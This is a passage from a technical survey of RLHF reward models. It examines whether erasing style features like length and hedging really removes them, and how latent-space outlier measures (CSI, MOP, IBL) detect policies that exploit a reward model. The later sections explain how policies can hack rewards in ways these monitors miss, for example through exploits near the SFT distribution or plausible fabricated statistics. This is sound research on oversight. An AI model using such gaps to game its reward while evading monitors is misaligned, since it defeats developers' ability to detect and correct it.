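A more direct test would split the Anthropic test pairs by whether annotators chose the longer or the shorter answer, as Zhao and colleagues did for standard reward models. If InfoRM filters out length, its accuracy should fall where the longer answer won and rise where the shorter one did. If it mainly removes weak or accidental cues, its accuracy should hold steady or rise in both groups. Scoring the same answer rewritten at several lengths would show how much length bias remains. Comparing policies at matched answer lengths, as Chen and colleagues did for ODIN, would show whether the answers are better or merely shorter.

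## Does removed information return through nonlinear paths?

Whether a style feature stays out after an adversary or a projection removes it depends partly on what "removed" means. Researchers use the word for at least three different claims. Here $H$ is the hidden state, $A$ is the attribute and $r$ is the score.

- *Linear erasure*: no linear classifier predicts $A$ from $H$ better than a constant guess.
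- *Full erasure*: no classifier of any kind does, so $I(H;A) = 0$.
- *Score independence*: the score has the same distribution whatever the value of $A$, so $I(r;A) = 0$.

Full erasure implies both linear erasure and score independence, but neither of those implies the other or full erasure. Projections are designed for linear erasure and DIR's penalty is designed for full erasure, while a developer who is about to train a policy mostly needs score independence.

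### An attribute that a linear probe misses

Let $u$ be +1 if an answer endorses a claim and −1 if it rejects the claim. Let $v$ be +1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if not. The answer agrees with the user when $u$ and $v$ match, so agreement is the product $uv$. Apart from the labelling, this is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which a linear classifier cannot learn.

Suppose the hidden state is simply $(u, v)$ and the four combinations are equally common. Agreeing answers sit at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, disagreeing ones at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and both groups average $(0,0)$. Equal means are exactly the condition in the LEACE theorem, so logistic regression ends up giving every answer a 50% chance of agreeing. A projection has no difference of means to subtract. (One can draw a line that isolates a single point and classifies three of the four correctly, but the usual training loss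 does not lead there. The theorem is about loss, not accuracy.)

A network with two hidden units solves the problem exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u-v) = |u+v|,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 2 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The table compares a few cases.

| Hidden state and reward head | Linear probe finds the attribute | Small network finds it | Score depends on it |
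|---|---|---|---|
| Length has its own direction, which the head ignores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement as XOR, linear head that reads only $u$ | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement as XOR, two-layer head | No | Yes | Possibly |

Real reward models probably also have a direction for agreement, since Fein and colleagues shifted agreement rates by projecting one out. The example shows only that hidden states can still contain information that a linear probe fails to find.

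### What linear erasure guarantees under a linear head

With a linear head, linear erasure does secure something about the score. If $A$ is a category, such as "has a list", every category has the same mean hidden state, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid A = k] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}[h \mid A = k] + b = w \cdot \mathbb{E}[h] + b.$$

The average score is the same in every category for any weights $w$, so retraining the head does not change this as long as the head stays linear and the hidden states stay fixed.

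Equal averages do not stop one group from winning most comparisons, and even when the comparisons are balanced, selection can favor one group. Suppose that a list makes a good answer look better and a bad one look worse, so that answers with lists score +2 or −2 with equal probability and answers without lists always score 0. The averages match, and an answer with a list beats one without in exactly half of all comparisons. Now apply best-of-$n$ sampling, with lists in half the candidates. The chance that the winner has a list is

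$$1 - (3/4)^n + (1/4)^n,$$

which is 69% for $n = 4$ and 99% for $n = 16$. Selection depends on the top of the score distribution, and linear erasure controls only its centre. Reinforcement learning also moves toward the highest scores, so it should have the same problem.

The guarantee is weaker still for a numerical attribute such as length $L$. Linear erasure then means zero covariance between $L$ and every entry of the hidden state, which gives

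$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, L) = w \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(h, L) = 0$$

and nothing more. Suppose that answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words are equally common and that their average scores are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The correlation between score and length is exactly zero, and so is the rank correlation. A policy that writes 350-word answers can nevertheless raise its reward simply by writing more.

Correlation penalties like ODIN's would not penalize this score. Neither would DIR, even with a perfect estimator, because its attribute records only which of two answers is longer. If lengths are symmetric around 300 words, knowing which answer is farther from 300 doesn't help predict which is longer. A developer can remove most of the remaining dependence on length by sorting answers into five length bins and erasing the bin as a categorical variable. This evens out the average score across bins but removes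 up to four directions instead of one.

A perfectly symmetric curve is unlikely in practice, but the rewards that Zhao and colleagues measured were curved too.

### When the head or the backbone can adapt

With a multilayer head, even equal average scores are no longer guaranteed. In the list example, a head that computes the absolute value of the old score gives 2 to every answer with a list and 0 to every other answer. InfoRM's decoder has several layers, so projecting length out of its latent code would guarantee nothing about its scores. A head trained before the projection may not use such a pattern, since a simpler direction was available. A head trained afterwards will use the pattern if it lowers the preference loss. Retraining even a linear classifier can undo part of the benefit, as Belrose and colleagues found for gender and professions.

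Further training of the backbone, the transformer that produces the hidden states, is a bigger risk. Suppose a developer projects out a length direction, fixes that projection, and then continues training on preference data with the 58% tilt. A length bonus of about 0.32 still lowers the loss, and the earlier layers still carry length information, so the gradient pushes the hidden states of longer answers along the head's remaining weights. The hidden states still have no component along the removed direction, but length returns along one of the other 4,095. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep refitting the projection or run an adversary throughout training.

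### Recovery experiments on text classifiers

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether adversarial training removes an attribute from encoded text. They trained recurrent networks on tweets to predict sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age from the encoded tweet, while gradient reversal trained the encoder to make that prediction harder. The groups were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

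By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its outputs, which predicted the attributes with roughly 56% to 63% accuracy. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once reduced the leak but did not reliably eliminate it. A new classifier has an advantage because its inputs are fixed, whereas the adversary has to adapt to an encoder that changes at every step. DIR's estimator also has to adapt to a changing encoder, although its frequent updates should help.

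A leak of this size may matter less for a reward model than it seems to. Suppose the hidden states allow a classifier to guess which of two answers is longer with 60% accuracy. In the Anthropic data, the answer that looks longer would then win $0.6 \times 0.58 + 0.4 \times 0.42 = 51.6\%$ of pairs. The best bonus for looking longer is 0.064, and it goes to the shorter answer 40% of the time, so longer answers gain about 0.013 on average, compared with 0.32 when the length information is perfect. This calculation covers answers like those in the training data, but a policy may find kinds of answers whose length is much easier to detect from the hidden states.

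Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried erasing against nonlinear classifiers in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*. A kernel implicitly expands a vector into many more features, such as products of its entries, so that a linear classifier on the expanded vector is nonlinear in the original one. With products included, $uv$ is itself a feature, so a linear classifier can solve the XOR example. They erased gender from word vectors in several such spaces and mapped the results back to the original space. Classifiers that used the same kernel could no longer predict gender well, but other nonlinear classifiers still could. They concluded that exhaustively erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept was still an open problem.

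The XOR example suggests why. Giving the two groups the same mean and covariance matrix would remove $uv$. But if the attribute is the product of three such coordinates, the groups already have identical means and covariances, and a network can still compute the attribute. The same construction extends to products of four, five or more coordinates, so matching any fixed list of statistics does not guarantee full erasure.

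Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise a different objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that a probe is likely to use other features even if some features predict the concept perfectly. Removing what the probe uses can then damage useful features and leave the concept in place. Their experiments on synthetic data, sentence pairs and tweets agreed with the theory.

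A small example shows both failures. Let the first coordinate of a hidden state track length and the second track content. Most long answers are at $(1,1)$ and most short ones at $(-1,-1)$, while a few long answers are at $(3,-1)$ and a few short ones at $(-3,1)$. The sign of the first coordinate identifies length perfectly. But a classifier that maximizes the distance between its boundary and the nearest points will weight both coordinates equally, because that gives a distance of 1.41, compared with 1 for the first coordinate alone. Projecting out the classifier's direction moves all the typical answers to $(0,0)$, which erases their content information. The other answers move to $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$, where the sign of the first coordinate still identifies length.

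The matched pairs that Fein and colleagues use reduce this risk, which is greater for attributes without such clean pairs.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, a two-class log-linear classifier (the kind that logistic regression produces) trained on linearly erased vectors cannot recover the erased concept. With more classes it sometimes can. In the list example, a three-class linear classifier can sort the values −2, 0 and +2 into three groups, and the middle group contains exactly the answers without lists. Each class score is linear, but choosing the largest is not, which is also why best-of-$n$ sampling could favor lists.

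### The cost of full erasure

Full erasure, where possible, can be expensive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information a representation can keep while hiding a concept perfectly, and what the data must look like for this to be possible. One limit follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Let $Z$ be the erased version of a representation $X$, computed without access to the attribute. Then

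$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X \mid A) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A),$$

because full erasure makes $I(Z;A)$ zero. The erased version can keep at most the information that remains in $X$ once the attribute is known.

A code that hides length and keeps as much other information as possible may still be useless for predicting quality. Suppose that half of all answers are long, and that 75% of the long answers and 25% of the short ones are good. If $X$ records length and quality, a code that hides length can keep at most 0.81 bits about $X$. A code reaches this limit by assigning 1 to long good answers and short bad ones, and 0 to the rest. In both length groups, 75% of answers get a 1, so the code hides length perfectly. But 75% of good answers and 75% of bad answers also get a 1, so the code contains no information about quality.

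A better choice for a reward model is the length-blind score that agrees with quality most often. This score can agree with quality in at most 75% of cases, because the two length groups must receive high scores equally often. The table compares one such score with LEACE. The original score is +1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, and the hidden state contains quality and length as separate coordinates.

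| Kind of answer | Share of answers (%) | Original score | After linear erasure | Average after full erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, good | 37.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Long, bad | 12.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Short, good | 12.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Short, bad | 37.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.33 |

Full erasure here has to assign scores of 0 or 1 partly at random, so it ranks some bad answers above good ones. Linear erasure still ranks every good answer above every bad one. It does this by leaving length readable from the score, since each of the four kinds of answer has a different score. It also scores short good answers a full point higher than long ones, although they originally scored the same.

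The erasure method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that the representation takes a finite number of values with a known distribution, which the paper acknowledges may be hard to estimate from little data. A reward model's hidden states are continuous vectors with thousands of entries, so a developer would first have to group them into clusters. This would discard the detail within each cluster, which may include much of what separates a good answer from a slightly better one.

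Li and colleagues raise a related concern about an existing reward-model method that penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between two distributions. This penalty can act on more than averages, but they argue that forcing whole distributions to match can push together the scores of answers that differ in substance. This harm does not always show at the strengths people use. In the maths experiments by Yang and colleagues, an MMD penalty aimed at length was slightly more accurate than the standard model, with 69.3% against 67.9% on familiar data and 83.6% against 83.0% on other datasets.

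### What happens when someone probes a reward model

The obvious way to check whether a removed attribute is still recoverable is to freeze the reward model and train a new nonlinear classifier to predict the attribute from its hidden states. The papers on DIR, CausalRM and mechanistic reward shaping (Fein and colleagues' projection method) do not report this test. DIR's estimator and CausalRM's adversary are used only during training. Liu and colleagues judged BiasReducer by its accuracy on benchmarks and by the policies trained on its rewards.

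Only Fein and colleagues trained new classifiers after removing information, and the ones they used in this null-space check were linear. For hedging, the new classifier's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56 in all five reward models, where 0.5 is chance. The results for length varied more, and the table shows them beside the gap between accuracy on verbose and concise correct answers.

| Reward model | Length AUC after removal | Accuracy gap before projection (points) | Accuracy gap after projection (points) |
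|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.59 | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.66 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.77 | −11.8 | −3.0 |

The AUC was a poor guide to how the score behaved in these five models. The AllenAI model had the least linearly readable length information left but the largest remaining gap, while the smallest Skywork model had the most information left and one of the smallest gaps. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two tests removed slightly different directions. The AUC test removed the classifier's direction, and the gap test removed the difference of means. Some of the gap may also reflect flaws in the verbose rewrites, which an 8-billion-parameter model produced.

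On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with convincing wrong answers, the unedited Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one on 98.8% of the questions it could answer and 87.2% of those it could not. With the projection, these figures fell to 74.3% and 23.1%. After the projection, a linear probe could find almost no hedging in the hidden state (an AUC of 0.52), yet hedging still usually lowered the score when the model could identify the right answer and raised it when the model could not.

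This looks like the XOR pattern in a real reward model. The head is linear, so the nonlinearity must come from the transformer layers below it, where the effect of a hedge depends on the answer that follows. Perhaps a hedge weakens the model's judgment of the answer, whether good or bad, so that high scores drop and low scores rise. Fein and colleagues count the result as a success, which is reasonable because a reward model should penalize hedging less when it is more uncertain. The remaining effect is harder to defend in other cases. On MMLU exam questions, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 2.9% of the time before the edit and 82.9% after it. Fein and colleagues want a shift in this direction, but this is a strong preference for an attribute that a linear probe can barely detect.

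### Does it matter what a probe can decode?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a policy is trained on the score, so if the score doesn't depend on length, it doesn't matter whether a classifier could recover length from the hidden state. DIR's objective fits this reply, since Li and colleagues penalize the hidden state only to bound the information in the *predicted preference*. A successful probe would show that the bound is above zero, but not that the prediction is biased. Edits to the reward head, such as BiasReducer's, leave all the length information in the hidden state by design.

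The reply is sound but limited. It makes tests of the score more important, and most of those tests are linear. Li and colleagues criticize earlier methods for relying on the Pearson correlation, which captures only linear dependence, but they report DIR's main length result as a Pearson correlation. They also plot average reward by length, and DIR's curve is flatter. In Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 test on maths problems, the projection lowered the average absolute correlation between score and length within a question from 0.076 to 0.007, but a reward that is U-shaped in length could also have a correlation near zero.

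The length test for CausalRM is better in this respect, because it compares average scores across length groups and would reveal a U-shaped relationship between length and score. CausalRM's scores also varied less across the groups than those of a model with the MMD penalty (a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.09). Yang and colleagues' edits to the final answer of a solution directly test whether changing one property of an answer, with the rest held fixed, changes the score. The result was similar when the edits turned a wrong answer into a right one, with CausalRM's score rising in 86.6% of cases, against 63.7% for the standard model.

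The score is also much easier to test thoroughly than the hidden state. Estimating the dependence between length and a vector with 4,096 entries requires a trained network, and a weak network may miss it. Because the score is a single number, a developer can group a few thousand answers by length and compare the whole distribution of scores in each group, including the top few percent that best-of-$n$ sampling would select. Comparing answers to the same prompt would avoid the pooling problem that affected ODIN.

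Probing the hidden state is still worthwhile if a developer will change the reward model after the removal. Retraining the head, replacing it with a multilayer one, or continuing training on new preferences can each turn readable length information back into a length bonus. The test takes little compute. For DIR, one would freeze the finished model and train a new two-layer network to predict which of two answers is longer from their hidden states, presented in random order. Running the same test on a standard reward model would show how much of the length information DIR had removed.

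## Do outliers in the latent space reveal overoptimization?

Developers would like to detect overoptimization regardless of which feature the policy exploits. Gao and colleagues could detect it from a fall in the gold reward, but there is no gold reward outside a simulation. Miao and colleagues propose monitoring InfoRM's 128-dimensional latent codes instead. They report that answers that exploit the reward model land far from the SFT model's answers in that space, while the trained policy's normal answers stay close to them.

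If this holds up, it is an easy way to detect overoptimization, since it needs no human ratings and the reward model computes the codes anyway. Miao and colleagues attribute the pattern to compression. In their account, a code that keeps little besides preference information is compact, so an odd answer stands out. They also cite work from other fields in which bottleneck codes help to detect unusual inputs. Most doubts about the method arise because an unusual answer is not necessarily a worse one.

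### Which answers count as exploitative

To test the claim, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answers were exploitative. The prompt lists three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excess caution, and straying far from the question. In one of their examples, an answer about soil for cacti covers drainage and acidity, wishes the user good luck, and then explains how to move a succulent outdoors.

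These failures are conspicuous, and the list leaves out flattery, heavy formatting, unwarranted confidence and invented facts. The evidence is therefore more about visibly degenerated text than about the subtle style biases that reward models pick up. GPT-4 also labeled only the trained policy's answers, so if the SFT model already refused too often, its refusals are in the reference group and count as normal.

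In 2024 Miao and colleagues trained policies against an ordinary reward model, encoded the answers with InfoRM, and plotted the codes for prompts from sixteen datasets, including AlpacaFarm, TruthfulQA and PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the answers that GPT-4 labeled exploitative lay outside the cluster of SFT answers. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and keeps neighbors together but does not preserve larger distances. The width of a gap in such a plot therefore means little, and the plot cannot serve as an automatic alarm.

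### The Cluster Separation Index

The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) turns the pattern into a number in three steps.

1. Cluster the trained policy's latent codes with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without a preset number of groups.
2. For each cluster $C_i$, compute the average code, and measure the Euclidean (straight-line) distance $d_i$ from there to the nearest SFT answer.
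3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

Suppose a policy has written ten answers. Eight form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT answer, and two form a cluster whose centre is 6 away. The CSI is $8 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 6 = 16$. With all ten in the near cluster it would be 5, and with five in each it would be 32.5. The index is a sum, so doubling the number of prompts roughly doubles it, and its values are only comparable between checkpoints that answered the same prompts.

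The published pseudocode for CSI loops over every label that DBSCAN returns, and the usual Python implementation gives all points outside any cluster the same label. Scattered outliers then count as a single cluster. If they lie on opposite sides of the SFT answers, their average falls in the middle and adds almost nothing to CSI. CSI should therefore work best when a policy has settled on one or two exploits and repeats them.

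On Anthropic-Helpful, the CSI of a policy trained with the standard reward model jumped between 600 and 700 training steps and stayed high. The policy trained with InfoRM had a low CSI throughout. On all sixteen datasets, the jumps in CSI coincided with the appearance of outliers in the plots.

The early-stopping rule looks for such a jump. Let $\Delta_t$ be the absolute change in CSI at evaluation $t$. Training stops when

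$$\frac{\Delta_t}{\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\Delta_i} > 10,$$

that is, when the latest change is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. If the first four changes were 1, 2, 1 and 2, their average is 1.5, and the fifth change has to exceed 15.

This rule detects sudden jumps in the CSI but can miss a gradual rise. If the CSI rises by the same amount at every evaluation, the ratio is always 1. Even if the CSI doubles at every evaluation, the rule does not trigger until the eleventh, when the CSI is about 2,000 times its starting value. The rule also triggers on a sudden drop, because it uses the absolute value of the change. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring lags behind training and requires the policy to answer a set of test prompts.

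### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

In 2025 Miao and colleagues replaced the index with a statistical test. They measure each answer's distance from the SFT answers with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which scales every direction by how much the SFT answers vary along it. With $s$ for the answer's code, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the SFT codes,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

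Suppose a code has two uncorrelated entries, and the SFT answers have mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.2 in those entries. An answer at $(3, 0)$ is 3 units from the mean, which is 1.5 standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.5. An answer at $(0, 1)$ is only 1 unit from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is 5.

If the SFT codes follow a Gaussian distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has dimensions. The test computes the probability $p$ that an SFT answer would be at least as far out as the answer being tested. In two dimensions $p = e^{-D^2/2}$, which gives 0.32 for the first answer and about 0.000004 for the second. An answer counts as an outlier if $p$ is below 0.01. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers that are outliers, so a policy identical to the SFT model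 should have a MOP of about 1%.

In 128 dimensions, a typical answer is far from the mean. The average of $D^2$ is 128, with a standard deviation of 16, and the 1% cutoff is about 168.

The choice of distance strongly affects whether exploitative answers stand out. Miao and colleagues compared three distances for Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm. With Mahalanobis distance, the exploitative answers formed a separate group. With Euclidean distance they overlapped heavily with the rest, and with cosine distance nearly every answer was close to zero. This later result weakens the case for the 2024 index, which uses Euclidean distance, though the index may be less affected by the overlap because it measures to the nearest SFT answer instead of the mean.

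### What the experiments found

The 2025 experiments cover fifteen datasets and the same four base models as the win-rate comparisons. Miao and colleagues report that, in every combination, answers that GPT-4 labeled exploitative had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other answers, which stayed close to the SFT distribution. In the training runs they show, MOP was low at first and then rose sharply for the weaker reward models. It stayed lowest with InfoRM.

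In an ordinary reward model's latent space, the outliers were more scattered, and many were answers that GPT-4 had labeled normal. Miao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM. Their evidence is two t-SNE plots, and the spaces plotted differ in size as well as training, since an ordinary hidden state has thousands of entries. A fairer comparison would compress the ordinary hidden states to 128 dimensions with a standard method and run the same Mahalanobis test on them.

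An appendix on MOP's reliability repeats the analysis for Llama2-7B on all fifteen datasets. It shows MOP over training beside plots of the codes, and MOP rises when outliers appear. This is a weak test, because MOP is by definition a count of outliers. The appendix doesn't report what a developer would want to know, which is how often the answers MOP flags are exploitative (precision), what share of exploitative answers it catches (recall), and what share of normal answers it flags by mistake (the false-alarm rate).

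The test's usefulness depends on how common exploitative answers are, as well as on how well the histograms separate. Suppose 5% of answers are exploitative, and the test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 45 exploitative ones and 95 normal ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. This would matter less for a whole training run, since a sharp rise in MOP could still be informative.

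The timing of the warning is also untested. The CSI results come from the chat experiments, which have no gold reward. Miao and colleagues had a gold model in their 2024 simulations, and plotting either measure against the gold reward there would show whether it signals overoptimization before the peak, at the peak or long after it.

### Distance from the SFT model also grows with improvement

InfoRM's decoder computes the score from the code alone. An answer with a higher score than any SFT answer must therefore have a code unlike any SFT answer's. With a linear decoder the relation is exact. If $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the SFT answers, then

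$$D(s) \ge \frac{|r(s) - \bar r|}{\sigma_r}.$$

Policy training is supposed to raise the score, and every rise beyond the usual range increases the distance in latent space, whether the answer is better or only exploits a weakness in the reward model. InfoRM's actual decoder has several layers, so the bound does not apply exactly, but the distance still depends on the score.

The table shows how large a shift MOP responds to, assuming 128-dimensional Gaussian codes and a policy whose answers all shift by the same amount. Shifts are in standard deviations of the whitened SFT codes.

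| Shift of the policy's codes | Average $D^2$ | Share of answers over the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 1% |
| 2 in one dimension | 132 | 2% |
| 5 in one dimension | 153 | 20% |
| 0.44 in every dimension | 153 | 20% |
| 1 in every dimension | 256 | over 99% |

A shift of 0.44 standard deviations is small in any single dimension, but it is enough for the test to flag a fifth of the answers, good or bad. A policy could instead move two standard deviations in a single direction, such as one that tracks length, and barely change MOP. The test responds to the total size of a shift and ignores its direction.

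However, policies trained with InfoRM beat the SFT model in GPT-4's comparisons while their MOP stayed low, so real improvement did not produce many outliers in these experiments. But the experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single pass over the prompts, starting from SFT models that could already answer most of them. A policy that learned to do something new, such as checking its own arithmetic, might move much further in the latent space.

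The test would also miss some overoptimization even with better calibration, because the codes contain only what the reward model's encoder keeps. If a policy makes up a plausible statistic that the reward model does not distinguish from a true one, the answer gets the same code as a well-sourced answer, so it exploits the reward model without being an outlier.

### Calibrating the 1% cutoff

The chi-squared cutoff is correct if the codes are Gaussian and the mean and covariance are known exactly. In practice both are estimated from a sample of SFT answers, and a 128-dimensional covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries. If the sample has 1,000 answers, about 14% of *new* answers from the same SFT model would exceed the cutoff, while fewer than 1% of the original 1,000 would. With 10,000 answers, 1.4% of new ones would. Too small a sample would make a policy look as if it had moved when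 it had not. This effect is probably smaller when the policy answers the same prompts as the SFT model, and it cannot explain the difference between the policy's exploitative and normal answers.

Before testing the codes, Miao and colleagues keep only samples within a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the distribution is closer to Gaussian. This does little harm if the codes are truly Gaussian, since dropping the outermost 5% of the reference answers raises the share of SFT answers over the cutoff from 1% to about 1.4%. If the codes have heavier tails, the filter removes the SFT answers that would have shown that ordinary text can be an outlier too.

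They mention in a footnote that they also apply a "locality-preserving mapping" that makes exploitative answers easier to distinguish, but the footnote gives neither its name nor its output dimension. A nonlinear mapping can change distances so that $D^2$ no longer follows a chi-squared distribution, and if it reduces the codes to two dimensions, the cutoff for $D^2$ is 9.2 instead of 168. The separation is also less surprising if they chose the mapping because it separates the two groups. It would help to see the results without the mapping.

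The trend in MOP can still be informative, because the same reference answers and processing apply at every checkpoint. But a MOP of, say, 15% does not mean that 15% of answers are exploitative.

### IBL: penalizing the distance during training

Miao and colleagues also use the distance to prevent overoptimization. Their Information Bottleneck Latent regularization (IBL) subtracts a multiple of it from the reward, so that the policy maximizes

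$$r(x) - \gamma\, D(s(x)),$$

where $s(x)$ is the code of answer $x$. They use $\gamma = 0.1$.

The usual KL penalty applies to the probabilities of individual tokens, so it penalizes the policy for rewording an answer even if the meaning stays the same. IBL doesn't penalize changes that the encoder ignores, which leaves the policy freer to explore but also leaves an exploit unpenalized if the encoder ignores it.

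IBL also takes little computation, because the mean and covariance of the SFT codes need computing only once. Miao and colleagues compare it with the KL penalty. The number of operations grows with the square of the code's length for IBL and with the size of the vocabulary for the KL penalty. With 128 dimensions, IBL takes about 16,000 operations, while the KL penalty takes 30,000 to 150,000. With 256 dimensions, IBL takes about 65,000, which is no clear saving. Both amounts are tiny next to the computation needed to run the models.

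**The link to pessimism.** Miao and colleagues offer a proof that IBL is equivalent to *pessimistic* reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximizes the lowest reward that the evidence allows. Suppose the score is linear, $\theta \cdot h(x)$, with a fixed encoder $h$, and the true weights lie in an ellipsoid of size $\sqrt B$ around the estimate $\hat\theta$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible score for an answer is

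$$\hat\theta \cdot h(x) - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h(x)}.$$

The second term is the Mahalanobis distance from zero, and replacing zero with the SFT mean gives IBL. The formula is sensible because the data give little information about the right weight along a direction in which the training answers hardly vary, so a high score that depends on that direction is less trustworthy.

Calling IBL equivalent to the pessimistic objective is too strong, however. The proof assumes a linear decoder, but InfoRM's is not linear. The proof also treats the answers in the preference data as independent draws from the SFT model, but in the experiments the preference data came from Anthropic and the SFT models learned from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Finally, the pessimistic objective uses the one set of weights that is worst for the policy *on average*, and the proof incorrectly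 replaces it with the worst weights for each answer separately. This makes IBL stricter than the pessimistic objective. Suppose half of a policy's answers have code $h$ and the other half have $-h$. Any weights that lower the first group's score raise the second's by the same amount, so the pessimistic objective has no penalty, while IBL penalizes every answer.

With a linear decoder, moving one unit of Mahalanobis distance in the most rewarding direction raises the score by $\sigma_r$, the spread of the scores among SFT answers, and raises the IBL penalty by at most $\gamma$. If $\sigma_r$ is greater than $\gamma = 0.1$, as it almost certainly is unless the scores are rescaled, the policy always gains by moving further. The penalty therefore mostly discourages drift in directions that earn little reward. Repetitive or rambling text may be drift of that kind, which would explain why the penalty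 reduces it.

**Results.** The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won and lost, as judged by GPT-4; the rest were ties. The first two test sets consist mainly of ordinary requests and the last two of harmful ones.

| Model and opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, InfoRM alone | 28.2–24.2 | 28.6–27.6 | 39.2–16.3 | 41.3–18.1 |
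| Llama2-7B, InfoRM with KL | 57.0–13.0 | 40.6–18.6 | 30.0–24.2 | 31.5–27.3 |
| Mistral-7B, InfoRM alone | 31.5–19.4 | 30.7–23.5 | 42.0–20.3 | 45.4–24.1 |
| Mistral-7B, InfoRM with KL | 50.7–15.9 | 44.8–17.7 | 33.3–27.2 | 36.7–28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM alone | 31.5–28.1 | 34.2–21.0 | 34.8–19.6 | 36.4–18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM with KL | 51.2–17.0 | 42.7–20.8 | 31.6–27.5 | 34.0–21.7 |
| Llama3-8B, InfoRM alone | 25.8–20.8 | 25.7–21.8 | 43.6–17.9 | 42.2–17.1 |
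| Llama3-8B, InfoRM with KL | 62.4–16.8 | 50.2–11.2 | 32.0–26.0 | 31.7–24.8 |

IBL wins more often than it loses in every comparison. Its average lead over the KL penalty is 34 points on ordinary requests but only 7 on harmful ones, where five of the eight leads are about 6 points or less. Its average lead over InfoRM alone is larger on harmful requests, at 22 points, than on ordinary ones, at 6.

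On harmful requests, then, a KL penalty constrains the policy nearly as well as IBL does. On ordinary requests InfoRM hardly needs a constraint, and the KL penalty made it much worse, perhaps because the coefficient was again too high for them. A weaker KL penalty on those prompts would be a simple alternative to test. Even so, a single IBL setting that works on both kinds of request is convenient, and on harmful requests InfoRM lost to the KL-penalized standard model without IBL but beat it with IBL (33.9–27.1 with Qwen2.5-7B and 42.1–18.8 with Llama3-8B on Anthropic-Harmless).

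### A penalized measure is no longer a check

Miao and colleagues cite the low MOP of policies trained with IBL as further evidence that IBL prevents reward hacking. But MOP counts answers whose Mahalanobis distance is over a cutoff, and IBL penalizes that same distance. A low MOP shows that the penalty worked, and it would be low even if the policy had found an exploit close to the SFT answers. Optimizing against a detector favors the exploits it misses. The GPT-4 win rates are better evidence for IBL, because the policy was not trained on them.

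A milder version of the problem affects InfoRM without IBL. InfoRM's latent space is a separate check on a policy trained against the standard reward model. But a policy trained against InfoRM gets its reward through that same space, so any exploit it finds is one that InfoRM scores highly.

Using MOP to tune the bottleneck carries a similar risk. Miao and colleagues found that MOP rose late in training when the compression weight $\beta$ was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 and above, which they take as support for using MOP to choose settings. But strong enough compression gives every answer nearly the same code, and then no answer is an outlier. If they measured each policy in the space of its own reward model, a low MOP could mean either that the policy has not overoptimized or that MOP can no longer detect it. They chose 0.1 over higher values to avoid discarding useful information, and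 the evidence for that choice is win rates judged by GPT-4, not MOP.

All the evidence for CSI, MOP and IBL described here comes from the group that proposed them. A maths policy trained with InfoRM in the CausalRM experiments would be a good test case, because it collapsed into truncated solutions without a final answer. If those solutions did not appear as outliers in InfoRM's latent space, outlier detection would have missed a clear failure.

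### Detectors that look elsewhere

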